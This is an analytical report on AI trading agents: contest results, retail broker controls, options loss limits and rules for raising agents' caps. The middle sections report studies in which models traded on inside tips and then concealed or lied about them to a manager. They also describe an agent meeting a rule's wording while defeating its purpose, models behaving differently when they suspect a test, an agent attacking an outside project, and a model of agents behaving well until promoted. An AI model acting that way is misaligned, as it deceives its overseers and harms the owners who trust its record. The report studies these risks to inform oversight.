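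According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, only Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek made money, finishing with $12,231 and $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799 left, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok 4 $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. On these figures, the six together lost about 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63%.

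An early profit can be misleading. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces Claude's account details from 20 October, less than two and a half days after trading began. The account was up 23%, mostly because of a Bitcoin position worth about $67,000 that Claude had opened with 20 times leverage. Two weeks later the account was down 42%. An owner who had raised Claude's limit because of the early gain would have exposed more money to the losses that followed.

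Ross, in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading and concluded that none of the six models had done anything better than random.

A later round had similar results. Eight models each started with $10,000 in each of four two-week contests on US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models had lost about a third of the total capital by the end.

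In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school started a longer trial, giving ten models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade currencies, precious metals and the S&P index at live prices. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that after six weeks the results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena. The school cautions that six weeks of results do not measure long-term ability.

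Both contests were much too short to rank traders. Over 17 days, luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 4.6, and over six weeks about 2.9. A very good trader might have a true ratio of 2, which would take most of a year to detect by the minimum track record length test. Nof1 saw the rankings change between trial runs. A live contest also can't be rerun on the same days to see whether the winner would win again.

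Qwen's two victories are weak evidence that it trades better than other models. If all ten models in Hong Kong had been equally good, Qwen would still have had a one-in-ten chance of winning there. The two contests used different versions of Qwen. Qwen models also ran every agent in DX Terminal Pro and almost all the active ones in DXAP, where most agents lost money.

Differences in how the models traded are easier to establish than differences in skill. In the technology-share contests, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Claude rarely bet on falling prices in any of Nof1's early runs, and Qwen consistently took the largest positions. An owner could use a few weeks of such evidence to set an order-rate limit or a leverage cap, but would learn almost nothing from those weeks about which models trade well.

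### What to examine besides the model

The choice of model may matter less than the contests suggest. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from DXAP with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But when the researchers repeated the same situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. A reviewer who tests an agent by replaying its decisions should therefore run each one several times.

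The two fleets also resolved conflicts between settings in opposite ways. In DX Terminal Pro, agents mostly followed the activity slider even when a user's written strategy pushed for more trading. In DXAP, which had the same five sliders, the written strategy often overrode the frequency slider. An owner can't tell from the labels which instruction an agent will follow, and has to test it by giving the agent two that conflict.

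The layout of the data also affects what agents buy. DXAP agents saw a list of the three coins that had risen most. They chose the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but not on the list. A developer who extended the list to ten coins would change what the agent buys, even with the same model and strategy.

Reviewers should also check that a change to an agent's instructions has taken effect. One DXAP agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later, apparently because the text remained in its memory. If an owner narrows an agent's mandate after a breach, the agent may keep following the old one unless someone clears its memory or the checking software enforces the new rules.

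An agent can also follow the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose. While developing Alpha Arena, Nof1 tested a limit of three consecutive decisions to do nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit, issued a new trading plan that changed nothing, and went back to doing nothing. Its record would have shown no violations. To catch this, a reviewer has to read some of the decisions that complied as well as those that software blocked.

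All of this requires detailed records. Ren and colleagues list ten things a reviewer needs in order to reconstruct a trading decision, including the model version, the inputs with their times, the contents of the agent's memory, the broker's record and any human intervention. None of the studies they surveyed recorded all ten. The agent's own account can't fill the gaps, because some DXAP agents reported earning funding payments in a simulation that never paid any.

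## Limits set by the customer: Robinhood and other brokers

At the retail brokers that now accept AI agents, the customer decides how much an agent may trade and whether it needs approval. A trading firm can have its risk managers go through an agent's records before raising its limits, but a retail customer has no such staff.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May 2026. Customers could connect an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside apps. According to Robinhood's launch announcement (2026), the agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. The customer gets a notification of every trade, can follow the agent's activity and profits in the app, and can disconnect it with one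 tap. This stops further orders, but the customer still owns whatever the agent bought.

At first, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a support page from June, lists tools for reading balances and for simulating, placing and cancelling share orders, but none for moving money between accounts. The deposit therefore capped losses, so an agent with $5,000 in cash and no ability to borrow could not lose more than $5,000.

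But that limit rises with the agent's profits. If an agent turns $50,000 into $65,000, it can then hold $65,000 of shares, even though no one decided to raise the limit. A customer who wants to keep the limit at $50,000 has to withdraw the gains.

The agent can trade only in the separate account, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once the AI provider has that information, the provider's own terms apply to it.

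At launch, whether customers were asked to approve each order seems to have depended partly on the agent. Robinhood wrote that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", and warned that an agent told to act without asking could trade without confirmation.

At the end of September, Robinhood introduced agents that need no technical set-up. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that customers could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, give instructions in plain English, and limit how much the agent trades at a time. Roberts described approvals as optional. At the end of October, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, listed them as on by default, although Finder noted that Robinhood was still rolling them out. Finder also reported that agents could by then trade options and crypto as well as shares.

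The cap applies to each trade and not to the total, so the customer needs to choose the deposit just as carefully.

Roberts reported that by late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. That is about 200 a day per account, so the count may include requests for data as well as orders.

### Coinbase, eToro and Interactive Brokers

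Few brokers offer anything similar. *Best Brokers For AI Agent Trading In 2026* (2026), a comparison updated in November, checked 142 brokers and found fewer than ten with agents that could actually trade. Its publisher can earn a commission when readers open accounts, so its rankings deserve some caution, but its descriptions of the controls are useful.

| Broker | Does the customer approve each order? | Other controls |
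|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | By default | Separate account, cap on trade size |
| Coinbase | Depends on the limits the customer has set | Customer-set limits and permissions |
| eToro | Not once the customer has configured the agent | Separate portfolio, restricted permissions |
| Interactive Brokers | Yes, with its standard connection | The agent only drafts orders |

Interactive Brokers has started to move away from requiring approval for every order. In October it began letting agents in some regions trade autonomously within a separate section of the customer's holdings.

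### Raising the cap

Robinhood's product and support pages do not tie the cap to the agent's record, and the November comparison lists no such link among the safeguards at Coinbase, eToro or Interactive Brokers. This suggests that customers can raise an agent's cap whenever they like, whereas a bank would want someone outside the trading desk to approve the increase.

So there is no minimum period of clean trading and no review date. The owner in the opening example could have deposited $250,000 on the first day. They could also lower the cap at any time, but are not required to after a breach.

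Changing the model doesn't appear to reset anything either. A customer who has watched OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna trade for two months can switch to GPT-6 Sol, though Luna's record is very little evidence of how Sol will trade. Many customers may soon consider switching, because Robinhood planned to offer Luna free only until the end of 2026.

Customers also have to compile the conduct record themselves. The app shows them trades and profits, which are a poor guide to skill over a few months. Approvals can provide better evidence, because every order a customer declines shows what the agent would have done alone. A customer who has noted that they declined 6 of 120 orders, and why, has a much better basis for turning approvals off than one who has only watched the balance.

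### Who bears a loss

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes all the risk of the agent's orders and is responsible for monitoring the agent. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve a dispute, but Robinhood's announcement includes no promise to repay losses.

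These terms were easier to defend in May, when every customer brought an agent from elsewhere. Robinhood now offers the agents in its own app, and the October product page still has the same disclaimer. According to Roberts, the company holds that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that acting on its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. Whether it counts as advice matters because a US broker has to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. I find the comparison with a friend weak, since a friend who suggests a trade doesn't place the order. Roberts thinks it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

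FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the annual oversight report it published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and reach decisions through steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to require human review, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. Existing rules still apply, including the requirement that each broker have a supervisory system suited to its business.

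In January 2026, FINRA followed this with a post, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, listing the kinds of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. These included agents that devise strategies and execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. The post created no new requirements. Both statements are mainly about agents that brokers use in their own business, so they don't settle what a broker owes a customer who connects an outside agent. Robinhood's in-app agents are arguably closer to what FINRA had in mind.

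In a letter of 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked the SEC 13 questions about AI agents at retail brokers. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended funding limits, position limits, order-size limits or approval procedures. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, what liability AI developers bear, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

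The letter asked for answers by 31 July, but elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public reply by 13 August. In May, before the letter, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had praised the agency's handling of electronic trading systems in the 1990s, when it let new platforms operate under lighter rules than full stock exchanges (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). That suggests some reluctance to impose strict limits early, but it doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes.

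### When the deposit does not limit the loss

A customer who buys shares with cash can lose only the deposit. Options can remove that protection.

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. Whoever sold the put has to buy the shares at that price if the buyer asks. Suppose an agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and, for protection, buys one with a strike of $95. It collects $1 a share overall. If the share price falls to zero, the agent loses

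(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400

If it leaves out the protective put and still collects $1 a share, it could lose

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900

In both cases the agent has made the same bet on the share's direction and sold one contract, so a cap on the number of contracts would allow either. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares. If the agent sells a call without protection, its potential loss has no upper limit, because the share price can keep rising.

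The example comes from *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026), which studies how well options-trading agents guard against such losses. Wang and Saxena searched GitHub and filtered the 765 projects they found by keyword. They read the remaining 468, of which 215 used a language model in options decisions. They also collected eight interfaces that brokers provide for agents.

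They then scored 26 systems in detail: all eight broker interfaces, two academic systems, the seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (a rough measure of popularity), and nine less popular projects chosen for their varied designs. For each of 18 safeguards, they recorded whether it was enforced by something outside the model, was optional or depended on the agent's cooperation, or was not mentioned in the public documents.

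| | All 26 systems | The 8 broker interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 | 8 |
| Can trade without mandatory human approval | 17 | 6 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 | 6 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 | 3 |

Only 4 of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate the worst possible loss beforehand and enforce a maximum. Limits on order size are more common, but they don't cap the loss. Of the 13 systems that can reach an unlimited loss, 4 have an order-size limit.

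Of the 17 systems that can trade without mandatory approval, ten have no approval step. The other seven have one that the agent can clear itself, that is off by default, or that a setting removes. At the broker tastytrade, for example, an agent has to request a trial run before it submits an order, but it can then use the result to authorize the real order itself. The trial run catches some careless errors but doesn't require a person to approve the order.

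Requiring approval doesn't cap the loss either. The standard connections at Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order, but both can still expose the customer to an unlimited loss if the account allows it. If an agent leaves out the protective option, the order would still look ordinary and collect some money, and a customer could easily approve it. Wang and Saxena recommend that the approval screen show the broker's own calculation of the worst possible loss.

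Robinhood's customers can let an agent trade options without approval, but the order tool doesn't offer unprotected selling. In the study's scoring, the worst result is that the customer has to buy or sell shares under an option the agent sold. For example, if the agent sells one put with a strike price of $100, the customer may have to spend $10,000 on shares that are now worth $4,000. Robinhood's product page also warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

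The study scored public documents, not live systems, so brokers may have safeguards they haven't described publicly. One person did the first round of scoring, language models helped with the rest, and nobody measured whether a second coder would agree. The totals for all 26 projects are a poor estimate of what is typical because they include nine less popular projects. The figures for brokers are more useful because the study included every broker interface it found. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

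Brokers already have a promotion procedure for options trading, but it applies to people. FINRA requires a broker to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading after reviewing their experience and finances. An agent connected to an account generally inherits that approval, even though the customer's experience doesn't show how the software behaves. Wang and Saxena propose a separate approval level for agents that excludes unprotected selling, which would remove the risk of unlimited loss from all six broker interfaces that have it. If a broker adopted this, it could naturally consider an agent's conduct record as part of the approval.

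### Whether customers should set their own caps

The best argument for leaving the decision to customers is that they are risking their own money. Banks restrict junior traders partly because a trader's losses fall on the bank. Private investors don't have to trade well for three months before they deposit more, and it would be odd to stop them from giving an agent money they could put into a single risky share themselves. They also know better than the broker how much they can afford to lose. This argument is fairly convincing for an agent that buys shares with cash in a separate account.

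A broker couldn't judge an agent's skill from a few months of profits any better than the customer can. It could judge conduct better, because it can see how thousands of agents using the same model behave, including the orders its software blocks, while each customer sees only one agent. The broker could notice that agents using a new model version often attempt orders that exceed their limits before most customers have seen it happen once. The lack of an independent reviewer therefore matters more for judging conduct than for judging skill.

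Customers who set their own caps are also likely to raise them at bad times. If none of the agents in Robinhood's 150,000 accounts had any skill, and each had an even chance of making money in a quarter, we would still expect about 9,400 to make money four quarters in a row. Their owners couldn't easily tell that the profits came from luck. Many of these runs would probably happen during the same rising market, so many customers could raise their caps shortly before prices fell.

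The timing of the owner's deposits can cost more than the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the agent in the opening example gains 10%, taking the account from $50,000 to $55,000. The owner is impressed and adds $195,000, bringing it to $250,000. The agent then loses 10%, or $25,000. Over the two periods the agent's return is −1%, but the owner has lost $20,000.

Individual caps also can't prevent a rush like the one into FEET, and a rush is more likely when customers choose from the same few models. The broker would have to set a combined limit even if customers decided everything else.

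A broker could leave the choice with customers and still make hasty increases less likely. It could apply a lower cap immediately but wait a week before applying a higher one, and let the customer cancel the increase during that week. The screen for requesting an increase could show the agent's profit alongside its largest position so far, the orders the broker's software blocked and the orders the customer declined.

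## An AI trader that used inside information, and what good behaviour proves

Software can block an order for being too large, but it usually can't tell whether the agent had an illegal reason for placing it. An agent that buys 100 shares after reading a confidential message about a merger sends the same order as one that buys them after reading the news. The illegal purchase is within every limit, so it enters the conduct record as a clean trade.

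### GPT-4 at an invented firm

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested whether a language model would trade on inside information. Shkolnikov (2026) describes the test in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The researchers had GPT-4 play Alpha, an AI investment manager at an invented firm called WhiteStone, and put it under pressure to perform. A character named Sally told Alpha about a merger before it was public. Company policy prohibited trading on such a tip. If Alpha traded anyway, it had to explain the trade to its manager, Amy.

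GPT-4 used the tip and then avoided disclosing it, although the prompt didn't directly tell it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from stressing profit to strongly discouraging insider trading. The market opportunity and the pressure to perform stayed the same.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so later versions of the experiment are a better guide.

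### How often newer models used the tip

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the scenario on seven downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They combined four sets of instructions with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times per model, for 14,000 runs. In every run, public advice was to hold the share, but a private message revealed an imminent merger. Another language model classified the results, and a person who checked 700 runs agreed with it every time.

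A single agent traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In about 91% of those runs, it hid or misrepresented the tip's role in its report. When the manager then asked directly, the agent nearly always kept to its false account.

The researchers also split the job among three agents: one gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported it.

| Situation | One agent used the tip | Team of three used the tip |
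|---|---|---|
| The firm's survival is at stake | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Detection is unlikely | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| Weak prior refusal | 35.0% | 57.0% |
| Strong prior refusal | 33.1% | 59.7% |
| Detection is likely | 22.1% | 61.5% |

Single agents used the tip about half as often when detection was likely as when it was unlikely. So a clean record built while a person checked every order may overstate how well the agent would behave if its owner removed approvals.

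Instructions had an even larger effect. Single agents told to act ethically traded on the tip, misreported it and kept up the deception in 7% of runs, against 60% for those told to be ruthless. But ethical instructions were much less effective for teams. When the firm's survival was at stake, ethically instructed teams kept up a deception in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. An owner who splits a well-behaved agent into three specialists should therefore treat the split as a material change, even if all three use the same model.

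Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, also helped. In tests by Onyame and colleagues, sustained deception by single agents fell from 31% of all runs to 16%, then to 6% after a second stage of training. A vendor's update could presumably raise or lower the rate, and an owner watching ordinary trades would see no difference.

These seven models date from 2024 and 2025 and are weaker than those most customers would now choose, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current commercial agent. Shkolnikov used newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, but measured how they reported a trade already made, so that experiment doesn't give a current rate of insider trading either.

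### Whether the model was playing a part

One objection to the experiment is that the model may have been acting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether a model in this scenario believes it is deceiving anyone, or takes the prompt as a request to play a deceptive character for a user who knows it is fiction. Shkolnikov argues that the experimenters supplied the role and the goal, so the result doesn't show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own.

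Shkolnikov's experiments support part of this argument. They measured how strongly each model favoured a false answer over a true one before it gave either. In one version, the prompt gave Alpha the goal of keeping its gains and said that an honest report would forfeit them. In another, it also supplied the tactic of crediting the trade to public analysis. The preference for concealment was much stronger with both the goal and the tactic than with the goal alone, by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

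Another result is harder to explain as the models acting out a script. They favoured concealment more when Amy didn't already know about the tip, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so it mattered whether a false answer could mislead her. The size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording, and for Qwen the effect almost disappeared under negative wording.

The objection matters less for an owner than for a theory of AI deception. A deployed trading agent also gets its role and profit target from a prompt, and an illegal trade is still illegal if the model was playing a ruthless trader. But the objection does affect what a track record can predict. If much of the agent's conduct comes from its assigned role, its record under a cautious prompt is poor evidence of how it will behave under an aggressive one.

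A single false report is also weak evidence of a lasting tendency, because language models usually generate text partly at random. In a simpler test about equipment logs, Shkolnikov found that models sometimes gave a false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability. This is another reason to replay a situation several times before drawing a conclusion.

### What a quiet record leaves out

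The agent in the opening example has three clean months. Suppose it receives a usable tip once a year on average, at random times, and trades on 35% of such tips. Even if the owner detected every misuse, the agent would have about a 92% chance of a clean three months. An agent that used every tip would still have a 78% chance, because most likely no tip would arrive in that time.

So the owner needs to know how often the agent had an opportunity to misbehave, as well as how often it did. Ten inside tips that it received and didn't trade on would be better evidence of how it handles inside information than thousands of ordinary trades.

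The reason for the restraint also matters. The best recent evidence comes from computer security. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that was not part of its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar temptation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

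Those two perfect scores deserve different amounts of trust. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. A trading agent could likewise have a clean record because its cap was too small to make a forbidden trade worthwhile, and raising the cap would remove that obstacle.

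Asking the agent what it would do is not a reliable substitute for testing it. In a replay of the original incident, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. An agent that correctly explains insider trading law in an interview may still break it during a difficult task.

### Behaving well in order to be promoted

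So far the agent has behaved well because no temptation came up or because something prevented it from misbehaving. It might also do so because good conduct leads to a higher cap. Economists studied this problem in people long before trading agents existed.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone deciding whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show reliability only through actions, so even one with bad motives may gain by being useful for a while. The theory also describes when it benefits such a partner to "cash in" on the reputation. In one of Sobel's models, a lender deals with a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy, and the loan gradually grows.

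A two-stage example shows the logic. Suppose an agent pursues profit and doesn't care about rules. The owner will notice its first serious breach and shut it down, so it can misbehave only once. A breach would add 10% of its cap to its profit, which is $5,000 at a cap of $50,000 and $25,000 at $250,000. Let q be the chance that a clean record gets this agent promoted before anyone replaces it. Ignoring its ordinary profits, the agent does better by waiting if

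q × $25,000 > $5,000

This is true whenever q is above 20%. With an even chance of promotion (q = 50%), waiting is worth $12,500 on average, so the agent behaves perfectly until it has the large cap, then misbehaves. The owner can't tell its three clean months from an honest agent's.

Suppose the next cap is only $75,000. The later breach would bring in $7,500, and a 50% chance of getting it is worth $3,750. The agent does better by taking $5,000 now, so the owner discovers the problem while the cap is still small.

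| Next cap | Gain from a breach there | Waiting pays if the chance of promotion is above |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | 83% |
| $75,000 | $7,500 | 67% |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $250,000 | $25,000 | 20% |

The same rule applies to each increase when an owner raises the limit in several steps. The more reliably the owner rewards good conduct, the smaller each increase has to be. If an agent with a clean record has an 80% chance of promotion at every review, each increase has to be under 25% to make waiting unattractive. Going from $50,000 to $250,000 would then take eight promotions, or two years of quarterly reviews.

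### When starting small exposes bad motives

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies the same trade-off with a manager and a new employee. In each period the manager chooses how important a project to assign, and the employee either cooperates or betrays her. If she raises the stakes quickly, an employee inclined to betray her waits for a bigger project, whereas raising them slowly leads that employee to betray her early, when it does her less harm.

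An employee is indifferent between betraying now and betraying in the next period when

α<sub>k</sub>x = α<sub>k</sub>Δ + δα<sub>k+1</sub>x

- α<sub>k</sub> is the stake in period k, between 0 and 1.
- x is what the employee gains from betrayal for each unit of stake.
- Δ is the length of a period, and also the ordinary reward for cooperating per unit of stake.
- δ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards worth less than immediate ones.

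Waiting is therefore just as good as betraying when the stake grows by a factor of (x − Δ)/(δx) each period. In the paper's example, Δ is 1, δ is about 0.905, and x ranges from 11.5 to 30 among ill-disposed employees. The break-even growth is about 7% per period for the most tempted (x = 30). It is under 1% for the least tempted (x = 11.5), so they'll wait even if the stakes rise very slowly. Employees who gain only a little more from betrayal than from honest work are therefore the hardest to expose.

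After the last promotion, the stake stops growing, so every ill-disposed employee who remains does better by betraying at once than by waiting another period. Likewise, the agent's good conduct on the lower steps is weakest as evidence just after the last increase in its limits, when the owner has most to lose. That would be a poor time to remove approvals as well. The owner should also set the top cap low enough to afford the loss from one serious breach, however good the agent's record.

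Starting small can still work well. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that when stakes begin low and grow, it quickly becomes clear which partners are good and which are bad, and that two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. Hua and Watson also summarize laboratory experiments in which people used low initial stakes to build trust, in one case with very little information about each other's intentions.

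But the manager has to keep to her schedule. In one of Hua and Watson's worked cases, every untrustworthy employee betrays in the first period, because later stakes rise too slowly to be worth waiting for. Anyone who cooperates in that period must be trustworthy, so the manager is tempted to skip ahead to the highest stake. If untrustworthy employees expect this, they have a reason to cooperate in the first period too. An owner who plans small steps but triples the cap after one good month would make the same mistake.

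The manager in this model also sees every betrayal immediately, and the relationship then ends. Insider trading is rarely detected that quickly. Nick Leeson began hiding losses at Barings within weeks, while the stakes were still low, but this didn't help the bank because nobody noticed. A small cap exposes bad conduct only if the owner can detect it without relying on the agent's own reports, such as by comparing its trades with the messages it received beforehand.

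The models apply most directly to people, who can plan for a promotion. A developer paid a share of the profits could run an agent carefully until customers raise its limits, then switch to a riskier strategy. The owner should therefore consider the developer's motives, even if the agent has no motives of its own.

### Planning or error

Anyone who claims that a deployed AI trading agent plans in this way should have to show evidence. The failures in the fleets and tests described earlier mostly look like error. Agents treated a ceiling as a target, followed a strategy the user had deleted, or sent orders that broke the rules in their prompts. An agent trying to earn a higher cap would have had good reason to avoid such obvious violations.

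AI agents that misbehaved outside trading have also tended not to wait and build up trust first. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code once, to pressure him into changing his mind. Järviniemi and colleagues think the task Mythos 5 had been given probably drove its behaviour, though they describe their evidence on motives as indirect.

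The distinction matters because low limits catch errors better than they catch planning. An agent that misreads a rule will do so even with a small account, so a few weeks at $50,000 may expose the mistake at little cost. The main exceptions are mistakes that depend on size, such as placing orders large enough to move the price.

A researcher could test directly whether agents follow the rules in order to earn a higher cap. Two groups of identical agents would get the same small cap and face the same temptations in simulated accounts. The researcher would tell one group that a clean record may lead to a higher cap, and the other that the cap is permanent. If the second group breaks more rules, the prospect of a higher cap is probably restraining the first, and the first group's good record is weaker evidence than it appears. If the groups behave alike, the owner has some reason to worry less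 about strategic behaviour, at least for that model and set-up.

The result would be hard to interpret if the agents realized that they were in an experiment.

### Tests that a model recognizes

In the AI Security Institute's October report, Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also more often suspected that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this increased suspicion. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in a live account if the model probably recognized the test.

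Anthropic has measured something similar in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Mythos 5.2, in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

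A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave unusually well, while one that believes the whole situation is fictional may be more willing to break rules. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It attempted an attack in 32% of runs, and nobody can be sure how it would have acted if it had thought the targets were real.

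The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release can't be the main form of control. It recommends putting more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. That fits trading well, since an agent trading real money under a small cap produces evidence that no simulation can.

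Live trading rarely gives the agent a chance to misuse inside information, though, so the owner will still need some tests. The most useful tests would probably look like the agent's ordinary work. A reviewer could take a real morning from the agent's log, add an invented tip about a company the agent already follows, and replay the morning with the order connection switched off. Replaying the same morning without the tip would show whether the agent would have bought the shares anyway.

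## Written rules for promoting and demoting AI agents

An owner with a clean log, a list of blocked orders and some test results still has to decide whether to change the agent's limits. The regulators and brokers described earlier leave that decision to judgment. In 2026, two groups of researchers published rules precise enough to work through by hand. One group's rules depend on how often a person corrects the agent, and the other's use a score that combines several signals.

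### Promotion by correction rate

*The Digital Apprentice*, which Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo published in June, gives each of an agent's skills its own level of autonomy. An agent could trade index funds alone while a person still approves every order it drafts in small-company shares. Each skill is in one of four states.

| State | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
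| Observe-only | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides the agent's learning |
| L0, sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Prepares outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Acts alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

For a trading agent, L0 could mean simulated orders and L1 real orders that wait for approval.

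Leaving the observe-only state takes just a person's permission after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate:

ρ = outputs a person had to correct / all outputs in the window

A window is a fixed number of consecutive outputs, and the windows that count towards promotion don't overlap. The skill moves up a level when it meets these conditions:

- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
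- The rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- If the owner has a validated automatic scorer, a large enough share of the window's outputs reach an acceptable score.
- A person explicitly authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

The paper gives a figure only for the three-window gap, so the other numbers in this example are invented. An agent at L1 drafts share orders in windows of 50, with a ceiling of 5%.

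| Window | Orders corrected | Correction rate | Rate three windows earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18% | None | Too early |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | None | Too early |
| 3 | 4 | 8% | None | Too early |
| 4 | 3 | 6% | 18% | Better, but above the ceiling |
| 5 | 2 | 4% | 12% | Meets both conditions |

After 250 orders, the owner can check the automatic scores and decide whether to let the agent trade shares on its own. The agent can't promote itself.

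The system demotes a skill automatically if the correction rate rises above a second threshold, or if the agent's situation looks too unlike those it has met before. With the threshold at 10%, six corrections in a window of 50 would trigger a demotion. To be promoted again, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorization.

This asymmetry suits trading because a bad agent left at L2 could lose much of the account before anyone looks. If software demotes a good agent by mistake, the owner only has to approve orders by hand for a few weeks.

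Because the rule requires an agent's correction rate to fall, an agent that needs corrections on 2% of its orders in every window never qualifies, and neither does one that never needs correcting. Passing the improvement test is also weak evidence that an agent has improved. With windows of 50 orders, an agent whose true rate stays at 4% would still beat its rate from three windows earlier about 40% of the time, by luck. An owner could reasonably drop this condition for an agent that has stayed under the ceiling for several windows.

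The correction rate also counts all errors equally. In a window of 50 orders, an order for one share too many adds two percentage points to the rate, and so does an order that puts the whole account into a forbidden stock. An agent that made the second error could still be well below a 10% demotion threshold. The owner should therefore add a rule that demotes the agent after a single serious breach, whatever the rate.

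Another problem is that nobody reviews each order at L2. The error rate then counts only the errors someone happens to notice, so it could fall to zero on the day of the promotion. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a ladder with a level that would help. This level, "autonomous-sampled", sits between approval of every action and full autonomy. The agent acts alone, and a person checks a sample of what it did. If the owner checks one order in ten at random, a window of 50 checked orders covers about 500 trades.

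Weber and Taneja did not test any of these promotions or demotions. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each part, with one language model writing professional advice and another scoring it before a person saw it. When the researchers switched to prompts on a new topic, the average score fell only slightly, from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for whether the advice gave a clear next step fell to 0.770. An owner who watches only the average could easily miss that drop.

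### When the reviewer stops checking

A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges this weakness, asks owners to monitor the reviewer's engagement as well as the agent's output, and recommends "periodic seeded checks".

The paper doesn't describe these checks further. In trading, someone other than the reviewer could plant faulty orders in the approval queue, with software ensuring that none of them can reach the broker. Suppose the reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%, and has corrected 4% of the agent's own orders. If the reviewer misses the agent's errors just as often, a better estimate of the agent's true error rate is

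4% / 0.40 = 10%

That is twice the 5% ceiling, so an agent that seemed to qualify shouldn't be promoted.
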